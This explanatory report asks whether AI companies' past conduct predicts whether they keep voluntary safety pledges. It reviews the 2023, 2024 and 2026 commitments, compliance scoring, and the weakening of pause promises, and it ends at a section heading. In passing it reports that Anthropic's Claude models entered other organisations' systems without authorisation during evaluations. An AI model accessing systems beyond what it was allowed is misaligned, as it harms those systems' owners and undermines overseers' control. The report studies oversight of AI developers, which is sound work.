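# Does a company's conduct on earlier technologies predict its conduct on AI safety?

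## The question, the companies and their pledges

Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI systems have made public promises about safety: to test models before release, to let outsiders check their work and, in some cases, to stop developing a model whose risks they cannot contain. No law required most of these promises when the companies made them, so governments, customers and the public have to decide how much to trust them. A common shortcut is to look at how the same company or executive behaved on an earlier technology, for example in handling users' personal data or harmful posts.

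In 2019 Meta, then called Facebook, agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, that it had broken a 2012 privacy order. In 2026 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, signed a White House accord on AI safety. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) gathers reports that the accord was also his idea and that he circulated the draft. Someone who judges Meta by the 2019 settlement would conclude that it will not keep its word on AI safety either.

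### What a record might predict

That conclusion combines several predictions. The weakest is that Meta will keep its AI pledges less well than companies with cleaner histories. A much stronger one is that Meta will break this particular pledge, or keep only some stated part of it. Another kind of prediction compares Meta only with its own past. One could predict that its conduct will improve, perhaps because its managers learned caution from the fine, or that it will get worse, perhaps because they have loosened their own rules before when a competitor pulled ahead.

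Companies' histories can predict which companies will keep more of their pledges without predicting how many each will keep. Suppose three companies with good, middling and bad histories go on to keep 95, 90 and 85 percent of their pledges. Their histories match the ranking perfectly, but a forecast that the worst company would break a given pledge would be wrong 85 times in 100. If the figures were 30, 20 and 10 percent instead, the ranking would be the same, but even the best company would probably break a given pledge. The ranking also doesn't show change over time, since all three companies could double their breaches in a year and still rank in the same order.

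The predictions also serve different people. A regulator with one inspection team and six companies to visit needs the predicted order. A legislator deciding whether a voluntary promise makes a law unnecessary needs the predicted level, because knowing that one company is more reliable than another helps little with that decision. A prediction about change matters most to someone who already follows a company and wants to know whether a new chief executive or penalty should alter the forecast.

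A pledge is a public promise about future conduct that no law required when the company made it. Adherence is how far the company does what it pledged. A company's record is its documented conduct before, or outside, the AI pledge for which someone is forecasting adherence. The record can include conduct on AI. For example, what OpenAI did about its 2023 promises is part of its record for the promises it made in 2026.

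### The pledges

President Joe Biden's administration announced the first joint set of pledges on 21 July 2023. According to the Associated Press's *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden’s AI safeguards* (2023), seven US companies took part: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* lists the eight that joined in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen. The companies promised, among other things, to have internal and external testers check their systems for security problems, to make progress on sharing information, and to develop technology for detecting AI-generated content. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, never publicly appeared among the signatories, according to FedScoop's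 *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*.

The 2023 pledges had no expiry date, so anyone who scores them on conduct from 2025 onward must first decide whether they were still in force. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all sixteen companies whether they would keep them. Inflection AI and Scale AI said yes, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, and several others sent general statements about responsible AI.

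The British and South Korean governments announced the next set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. ("Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable general-purpose models.) Sixteen companies signed at the start, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the French developer Mistral AI, and Nvidia joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. Each also made a pause commitment, a promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. Keeping this promise would cost a company more than keeping any other in the four sets. It is also the hardest to check, because the company itself runs most of the tests that would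 trigger it.

A safety framework is a company's own published rules for testing advanced models and for limiting their development or release when risks are high. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in May 2024, all before the Seoul summit. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the common design. The developer announces how it will test for dangerous capabilities, which results cross a threshold, and which security measures it will apply to a model at each threshold. It then runs the tests at set intervals. For instance, a framework might allow a model that can give real help to someone building a biological weapon to be sold only after specified safeguards are in place. Because each company writes its own thresholds, a company that fully follows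 a lax framework can do less for safety than one that partly follows a strict framework.

Safety frameworks are no longer purely voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires every large frontier developer to publish a framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has similar requirements. In the European Union, as Zhang and colleagues explain, developers can use a voluntary code of practice, which includes such a framework, to show that they comply with binding duties under the AI Act. A framework from 2023 or 2024 was therefore a pledge in the sense used here, but one that a company first published in 2026 to satisfy California's law was not. Forecasts about the older frameworks also have to account for the new laws, since a company that follows its 2024 rules in 2027 may be doing so because the law requires it.

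The newest set is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Trump and six executives signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. It also goes by the title White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name that Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, uses. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed the text, Stan reports, but neither company signed. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the wording. Each company undertakes to:

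1. run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that the models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways;
2. empower an internal team to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
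3. bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls;
4. designate an independent committee of its board of directors to receive the reports and see that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. As background to the words about hacking, Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models entering other organisations' systems without authorisation during evaluations, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed their own testing incidents.

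The text of the accord is under 400 words and states no mechanism for holding a company liable for a breach, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, likewise reports that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Musk said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework".

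The September text had no dates either, but the White House published some in December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to hold" a meeting of the board committee. Dated promises suit forecasting much better than a general promise of robust controls, but these have gaps. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could hire one on 30 December, leave the audit unfinished for a year and still have met its own deadline. Read literally, the promise to "aim to hold" a meeting would also allow a company not to hold one.

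The pledges also vary in how much they require beyond what the companies were already doing. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the signatories had already taken some of the accord's steps in some form or committed to them. FedScoop made a similar point about the 2023 promises. A company that keeps a promise to continue what it already does shows hardly anything about how it would treat a promise that cost it money.

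### Companies with long records and companies without

Twelve companies matter most for the question, and they differ greatly in how much history anyone can examine.

| Company | Founded | White House, 2023 set | Seoul, 2024 set | White House, 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 1911 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | 1975 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Apple | 1976 | Yes (joined 2024) | No | No |
| Nvidia | 1993 | Yes | Yes (joined later) | Yes |
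| Amazon | 1994 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google | 1998 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 2004 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | 2023 | Not publicly identified | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral | 2023 | No | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | No | No | No |

The seven companies from IBM to Meta were in business long before they made any AI pledge, so they have court files, regulators' orders and old promises that an outsider can compare with what happened. The other five have little or no history from before AI. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, signed none of the three joint sets of pledges, but it did sign a Chinese set in December 2024. According to Zhang and colleagues, it and sixteen other companies, including Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance, promised to assess the safety of their models before release and to keep testing them afterwards.

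Nvidia and IBM have long histories, but Nvidia mainly sells chips and IBM mainly sells to other businesses, so neither has had much opportunity to mishandle people's photographs on a large scale or leave dangerous posts online. Their clean records on those subjects reflect their line of business at least as much as their character. xAI merged in 2025 with X, formerly Twitter, and is now part of SpaceX, so its record is short or long depending on whether one counts those companies' conduct as its own.

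Of the six companies that signed in September 2026, only Google, Meta and Nvidia have long records, and Nvidia's includes little on personal data or online speech. A forecast of the accord based on conduct in those two fields is, in practice, a forecast about Google and Meta.

### Base rate, persistence and detection bias

There are so few AI companies that most of the evidence has to come from other industries and earlier promises. Judging how far that evidence applies to AI companies requires three statistical ideas. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

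A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a comparable group, before anything is known about the individual case. If companies made 200 voluntary pledges of some kind and kept 140 of them, the base rate is 70 percent, and that is the sensible forecast for a new pledge from a company with no history. If companies with bad records made 100 of those pledges and kept 60, while companies with clean records made the other 100 and kept 80, a bad record lowers the forecast from 70 percent to 60. The company will still probably keep its pledge, and treating its bad record as proof of a coming breach ignores the base rate. The forecast also depends on which pledges are counted as comparable. Hiring an auditor by a fixed date and halting a profitable model are both voluntary AI pledges, but they are so different that a pooled rate is a poor forecast for either.

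Persistence is the tendency of companies that behaved worse than others in one period to do so again in the next. Suppose 100 companies are divided into a worse half and a better half by their violations over five years, and divided again by their violations over the following five. If conduct in the two periods were unrelated, about 25 of the 50 companies in the worse half would be there again. If 35 are, conduct has persisted, because a company from the worse half had a 70 percent chance of staying there, while a company from the better half had a 30 percent chance of falling into it. These figures measure only how companies rank against each other, so they would be the same if every company had halved its violations between the two periods. The usual argument about AI companies also requires conduct to persist from one field to another, such as from privacy or content moderation to model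 safety, where different staff may do the work under different pressures.

Detection bias arises because recorded violations depend on how closely a company is watched as well as on what it does. Uneven scrutiny can create the appearance of a lasting difference in conduct between companies where there is none. Suppose two companies each commit 20 violations a year. Regulators and journalists catch half of those at the famous company and a tenth of those at the obscure one, so the public record contains ten violations for the first and two for the second, year after year. The famous company looks like a habitual offender, five times worse than the other, although both behaved identically.

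Age has a similar effect. At one recorded violation a year, a company founded in 2004 would have more than twenty by 2026, and one founded in 2023 would have about three. Self-reporting also affects the count. Anthropic's four hacking cases are public because Anthropic published them, and a company that never searched its logs would have had nothing to publish. Counting violations per year or per investigation removes some of the distortion, but the second method works only where someone has counted the investigations.

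## Measuring whether AI safety pledges are kept

A forecast that a company will keep a pledge means little until someone defines what counts as keeping it. One easy case is the September 2026 accord's deadline of 31 December 2026 for hiring an external auditor. After that date, a scorer can give each company one of four results.

- The company kept the pledge if an auditor confirms that it signed a contract by 31 December.
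- The company broke the pledge if it admits, or documents show, that it had hired nobody by then.
- The company rewrote the pledge before it bound if, for example, it announced in mid-December that its own staff would do the audit instead.
- The result is impossible to verify if the company announces that it has an auditor but will not name the firm.

Promises that a company rewrites or withdraws need their own category, separate from "kept" and "broken". Otherwise, a company could withdraw every demanding promise before breaking it and still have a perfect record. Counting every rewrite as a breach would also be unfair, since some promises turn out to be badly designed. Promises that have not come due stay out of the count. For example, if no model has crossed a company's danger threshold, the company has neither kept nor broken its promise to pause at that threshold.

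The share of pledges a company has kept can depend heavily on how rewritten and uncheckable pledges are counted. A hypothetical company made 20 pledges, kept 8, broke 2, rewrote 4 and left 6 that nobody can check. It kept 80 percent of the pledges with a clear outcome (8 of 10). If the rewritten ones count against it, the figure falls to 57 percent (8 of 14). If all 20 are included and the rewritten ones still count against it, the figure is between 40 percent, if it kept none of the uncheckable six, and 70 percent, if it kept them all.

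Most AI pledges are also much vaguer than a deadline for hiring an auditor. In 2023 the companies committed "generally to empowering trust and safety teams". To score that pledge, someone has to choose which observable facts count as empowerment and apply the same test to every company.

### Thirty questions about the 2023 pledges

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured whether each of the sixteen companies that signed the 2023 White House pledges had kept them. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, with two to seven per commitment, all worded from the White House text. Only Google and Inflection AI earned the point for empowering their trust and safety teams, which required a company to publicly identify such a team and have documents showing that the team had adequate resources or the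 authority to deal with risks.

The evidence came entirely from what the companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, research papers, technical documentation and safety frameworks. The researchers searched by hand and with Perplexity, an AI search engine, and left out leaks, press reports and outside analyses. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They gave a 1 where the documents showed the company had done what the indicator described, and a 0 where they found no such evidence. The two agreed on 363, or 75.6 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

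Agreement of 75.6 percent is only roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement, because about half of the final scores were 1 and two people guessing in that proportion would have agreed about half the time. The 117 disputed scores average about seven per company. OpenAI finished one indicator ahead of Anthropic, which finished one ahead of Google, so the order of the top three could easily have been different. The gap of 21 indicators between OpenAI and Apple is much too large for these disagreements to explain.

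The last column of the table below counts the three indicators on the security of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

| Company | Indicators met (of 30) | Score | Weight security (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83.3% | 2 |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80.0% | 2 |
| Google | 23 | 76.7% | 1 |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73.3% | 2 |
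| Amazon | 20 | 66.7% | 1 |
| Meta | 20 | 66.7% | 0 |
| IBM | 16 | 53.3% | 0 |
| Nvidia | 15 | 50.0% | 0 |
| Salesforce | 15 | 50.0% | 0 |
| Cohere | 13 | 43.3% | 0 |
| Palantir | 11 or 14 | 36.7% or 46.7% | 0 or 3 |
| Scale AI | 11 or 12 | 36.7% or 40.0% | 0 |
| Adobe | 11 | 36.7% | 0 |
| Inflection AI | 11 | 36.7% | 0 |
| Stability AI | 11 | 36.7% | 0 |
| Apple | 4 | 13.3% | 0 |

Palantir and Scale AI each have two scores because the paper by Wang and colleagues is inconsistent about them, which also explains why people quote different averages from it. The published abstract gives a mean of 52 percent overall and 17 percent for weight security, while the body gives 53.3 and 22.9 percent. The detailed score sheet gives Palantir all three weight-security points, but the text lists it among eleven companies with none and states that no company received full marks. The score sheet produces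 the higher averages. The scores in the text, which also put Scale AI one point lower, produce 52.5 and 16.7 percent. The abstract also reports that eleven companies scored zero on weight security, which fits a mean of 17 percent rather than 22.9.

In the four-way coding, most of those eleven zeros for weight security belong under "impossible to verify" and should not be counted as broken promises. The companies promised to protect their weights but not to publish how, and a detailed account of a company's defences could help a thief. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required publication at all. Several of the signatories largely do not develop models and have few weights to guard. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company could satisfy an indicator without leaving a public trace.

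Some differences between groups of companies are large enough to remain credible despite these doubts. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced models, averaged 74.4 percent, compared with 40.7 percent for the other ten. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 percent, compared with 44.6 percent for the eight that signed that September. Both groups had more than fifteen months to produce documents, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories scored higher because the commitments suited their businesses better. Apple, which joined in July 2024, had only five months.

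In the 2023 text, the companies said they would follow the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. California's law on safety frameworks arguably covers some of those issues, so anyone who repeats the exercise on later conduct will have to decide which commitments still applied.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades how safely companies behave, whether or not they promised to. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. Its evidence goes up to 3 June 2026 and comes from public documents, press reports and a survey that five of the companies answered.

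Seven outside experts graded the companies against absolute standards. Each expert graded the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each area and then across the areas, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

| Company | Score | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
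| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

(The scorecard gives OpenAI a C, but the accompanying text gives it a C+ for the same 2.28 points.)

The index is of limited use for measuring whether companies keep their pledges. One of its 37 indicators tracks whether companies have honoured the Seoul commitments. On two others in the same area, companies earn credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could decline to do either without breaking any promise. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it did not return the survey, although the reviewers also had more serious complaints. They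 found, for example, that xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about releasing the model.

The choice of judges also matters. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises developers who release their models' weights for others to adapt, because their customers add their own safety controls. That might explain a low grade for safeguards, but not why Mistral had not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul.

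### What happened to the promises to pause

According to the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped their promises to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold.

Anthropic's change is the best documented. Its Responsible Scaling Policy set stricter safeguards for more capable models in a series of "AI Safety Levels". In the original wording, which PC Gamer quotes, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures could not keep up. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, write that Anthropic also described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

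However, the policy always allowed exceptions. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version went much further, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund conclude that all of the policy's commitments were conditional in principle, but that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise to pause and did not correct people who took it that way.

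Version 3.0, which Anthropic published on 24 February 2026, drops the pause commitment (Anthropic, 2026). It separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The first group includes keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. Security good enough to stop a state from stealing model weights used to be a commitment and is now a recommendation. Anthropic also added a public roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

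The company gave three reasons:

1. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high.
2. Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and turned their attention to competitiveness.
3. The safeguards for the highest levels might be impossible for one company to build alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged the strongest standard of weight security "currently not possible".

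All three stem from a worry about competitors. Anthropic argues that if it stopped and others did not, less careful developers would take the lead. Williams and Freund accept this reasoning, with reservations. As they see it, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause when the time came, or dropped it openly. They prefer the third option, partly because the second would have tempted the company to play down the risks of its models. But they also expect that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they fear that other companies will copy its retreat but not its new reports.

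Other readers were harsher. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient". According to Zhang and colleagues, the policy director of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, warned that without clear thresholds, danger could rise so gradually that no single step would cause alarm.

Under the four-way coding, this pledge counts as rewritten before it took effect, but that depends on accepting Anthropic's own account of how its models compared with the policy's thresholds. The company admits that some models had come close to thresholds and that it could not tell whether they had passed them. If one had, the promise might already have been in force when Anthropic removed it. Anthropic did keep another promise in the same policy. In May 2025, when it could not rule out that a new model had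 reached the threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons, it activated the next level of safeguards. It said it did this "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". A single compliance rate for the whole policy would conceal that Anthropic kept a promise whose burden was manageable and withdrew one it thought too burdensome.

The other three companies had made comparable promises. OpenAI's first framework ruled out releasing a model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards. Google DeepMind's listed pausing development or release as one response if safeguards were not ready. Meta promised in February 2025 to stop developing any model that reached its highest risk level. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI's updated framework "leaves room for adjustments on requirements contingent upon competitor behaviors", that Google DeepMind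 had in effect voided its pause commitments, and that Meta had backslid on its own commitments. The reviewers saw the same justification throughout, that a company need not apply its rules strictly if its competitors do not apply similar ones. All three cases also look like rewriting, but this coding is less certain than the coding for Anthropic because it relies on one reviewer's summary.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, goes further in a comment on the Future of Life Institute's website, accusing companies of planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Anthropic's version 3.0 would allow something close to that, though allowing it falls short of planning it. The company could publish a report finding the risk unacceptably high and still release the model.

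### Missing frameworks and uncounted computing power

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is much easier to score, because it had a deadline, the February 2025 summit, and anyone can look for the document. Zhang and colleagues count twenty companies that eventually signed. Eight of them had not published a framework, including all three Chinese signatories, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.ai. The other twelve, or 60 percent, had. Treating all twelve as having kept the promise is the most generous reading, because it includes any that published months after the summit.

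Little had improved by mid-2026. More than a year after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no framework from Mistral or Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), so both companies' pledges count as "broken". DeepSeek and Alibaba had no framework either, but they had not signed in Seoul, so this is a weakness in their safety practice, not a breach of the pledge.

Publishing a document costs little, and the company can make the text as lenient as it likes. Only 60 percent of companies did even that, so forecasters have no reason to expect a higher rate for promises that cost a lot of money.

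In July 2023, OpenAI promised to dedicate 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team studying how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Both leaders of the team left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. One leader, Jan Leike, wrote on leaving that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". People familiar with the team's work told *Fortune* that it never came close to receiving the promised share.

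A precise number makes a pledge easier to score only if people outside the company can see the quantities behind it. OpenAI's pledge set a percentage and a time limit, but the company never published how much computing power the 20 percent came to or how much the team used. It could also argue that alignment research elsewhere in the company counts towards the total, and the four years run until July 2027. The available evidence points to a breach, but strictly the result is "impossible to verify".

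### What a compliance score misses

Companies raise their scores on both measures by publishing more. Wang and colleagues chose to score companies on what they publish because this let companies control their own results and kept the comparison fair. As a result, a company that publishes little about its excellent safeguards scores worse than one that publishes a lot about mediocre safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers could also draw on journalism and whistleblowers, but the institute concedes that it cannot independently verify what companies say and often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice.

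Companies earned some points without any effort in the study by Wang and colleagues. The highest score for any commitment was 92.2 percent, for labelling AI-generated sound and images. Half of the sixteen companies made no models that produce either, but they still received the points. Four indicators cover this labelling, so a company could gain 13 percentage points from indicators that did not apply to it. A company with 11 points, including these four, met only 7 of the 26 indicators that did apply, which is 27 percent instead of 37. All sixteen companies also earned a point for belonging to an AI safety forum, because they had all joined the same government consortium.

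The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children by partnering with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. This rule makes scoring consistent, but it also means that a point is weak evidence about the company's overall conduct.

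Scores that count broken promises have the opposite fault, because they penalize ambition. A company that keeps seven of ten demanding promises scores 70 percent, while a competitor that promises only to carry on as before scores 100 percent and a company that promises nothing has no score. If such scores drew much attention, companies would learn to promise less. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by holding every company to the same eight commitments, and the Future of Life Institute avoids it by giving low grades to companies that have no framework.

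A more basic objection to tracking compliance is that many frameworks are so weak or vague that a company could follow every line and still be unsafe. On this view, observers should examine whether models are secure, well tested and under control, and pay little attention to companies' promises. That is good advice for someone who wants to know how dangerous a company is, but a legislator deciding whether to accept a company's next promise in place of a law needs to know how far its promises can be relied on. Safety is also hard to measure directly. The index comes closest, but its reviewers relied heavily on the companies' own disclosures.

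One way to serve both purposes is to list the practices that matter, whether or not anyone promised them, and record whether each company said nothing about a practice, promised it or adopted it. A company then gets some credit for a promise and more for keeping it, and observers can see both how safe its practices are and whether it keeps its promises.

### An outside check on Anthropic's August report

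Evaluators with access to a company's internal data can answer some questions that public documents leave open, as METR did for the risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. That case involved a dispute over the threshold for AI speeding up AI research in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and when AI is a plausible cause.

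In its public report, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

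METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

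The public statement in August was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it left out the doubt that Anthropic had expressed in private. A scorer using only public documents, as Wang and colleagues did, would have recorded that the company was still below its threshold. The consequences of crossing the threshold had also become milder. Williams and Freund explain that under the earlier policy, crossing a lower threshold for automated research would have required Anthropic to argue in writing that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Version 3.0 instead required it to pursue the relevant goals in its own roadmap.

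METR's reviews can change what a company publishes. METR (2026) revised its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public text. But METR is not a complete outsider. It worked with Anthropic on the original scaling policy in 2023, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the November assessment. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check much of the evidence for them.

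## How often company misconduct repeats in other industries

Researchers have tracked companies in other industries for long periods, in some cases more than fifty years. But they have mostly counted violations of law, and laws have inspectors and penalties that voluntary pledges lack.

### How many companies offend repeatedly

The American criminologist Edwin Sutherland made the first large count of court and government commission decisions against companies for *White Collar Crime* (1949). He covered the 70 largest industrial and mercantile companies in the United States over their lifetimes, which averaged about 45 years. He found 980 adverse decisions, an average of 14 per company. Sixty-eight of the 70 (97.1 percent) had at least two, which made them recidivists by his definition.

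That percentage is poor evidence of persistence, because two adverse decisions in 45 years is few for a giant company. If all 70 companies had been equally law-abiding and the 980 decisions had fallen on them at random, a given company would have had about a 1 in 90,000 chance of receiving fewer than two. All 70 would therefore almost certainly have counted as recidivists. Showing persistence requires comparing companies with each other over two periods.

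The totals also depend on which laws the researcher includes. In *Is "White Collar Crime" Crime?*, Sutherland (1945) counted 547 decisions against the 70 largest companies under laws on antitrust, false advertising, labour relations, and the infringement of patents, copyrights and trademarks. According to the criminologist Sally Simpson, the later count also covered fraud and wartime regulations.

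Sutherland thought that many violations were industry-wide, with practically every company breaking the same law. Where that is true, one company's violations are strong evidence about its industry but don't show how it compares with its competitors. He quoted a member of the Federal Trade Commission who believed that prosecution was so haphazard that businesses stayed out of court by little more than chance.

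Recent counts of violations by the largest companies have the same weakness as Sutherland's. *Exploring corporate violations through public data* (Oberheim, Davies and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Burns, Lynch and Smith of 50 top companies from the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies by revenue. All 50 reoffended within five years, but they averaged 12 violations a year, so it would have been very surprising if any had not.

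Larger and more varied samples give very different figures. Most of the figures below come from the survey of earlier research in *Longitudinal patterns of regulatory violations in chemical corporations* (Kluin, Blokland and colleagues, 2025).

| Companies | Period | What the researchers counted | Share with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 largest US industrial and mercantile companies | About 45 years | Decisions by courts and commissions | 100% |
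| 70 highest-ranked Swedish companies | 10 years | Criminal, civil and administrative court decisions | Over 85% |
| 4,036 Dutch inland shipping companies | 5 years | Recorded violations, mainly environmental | 66% |
| 12,578 US listed companies | 1994–2011 | Federal enforcement actions, product recalls and toxic emissions | 37% |
| 384 Fortune 500 companies | 1980–1984 | Antitrust convictions | 25% |
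| 3,385 large US companies | 1996–2013 | Alleged accounting fraud, bribery, anticompetitive conduct and environmental offences | 15% |

The measured rate of corporate misconduct is high when the count includes minor administrative breaches and low when it is limited to more serious matters, so there is no single base rate. A figure that includes late paperwork is a poor starting point for estimating how likely a company is to do something serious, such as hide the results of a dangerous test.

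The last row comes from a study by Simpson, Layana and Galvin, which also gives the best available estimate of how many companies offend rarely, occasionally or chronically. Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues (2026) report its results in *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers*, a review of 33 studies that each covered at least five years of violations. Nearly 85 percent of the companies never or almost never offended. Another 12.5 percent offended occasionally, at a low rate, and 2.9 percent, or about 100 companies, offended often. The highest count for a single company was 138 incidents.

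In other samples in the review, a small group of companies also committed a large share of the violations. Among 567 Dutch chemical companies, the 11 percent with the most violations committed 34 percent of the total. In Dutch inland shipping, just under 10 percent of companies committed almost half. A clean record is therefore too common in most large samples to distinguish a company much, but a record in the worst few percent is unusual enough to be worth investigating.

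Even the companies that offend most often can improve. The 2.9 percent in this group committed fewer and fewer offences over the 18 years, so anyone forecasting their 2013 conduct from their record in the late 1990s would have predicted too many.

Simpson and Schell found a related pattern in workplace safety violations at 55 paper, oil and steel companies. When they compared companies with each other, those with more past violations had more later ones. When they followed the same companies over time, violations led to fewer offences in later years. Both findings can be true. Suppose one company usually commits 20 violations a year and another usually commits 5. If the first commits 30 in a bad year, it may well drop back to 20 afterwards because a penalty worked, managers fixed the worst faults, or the year was a fluke. It would still have four times as many violations as the second company.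 A forecaster could therefore reasonably expect the first company to keep committing more violations than the second, but fewer than 30.

### Whether offenders break one kind of rule or many

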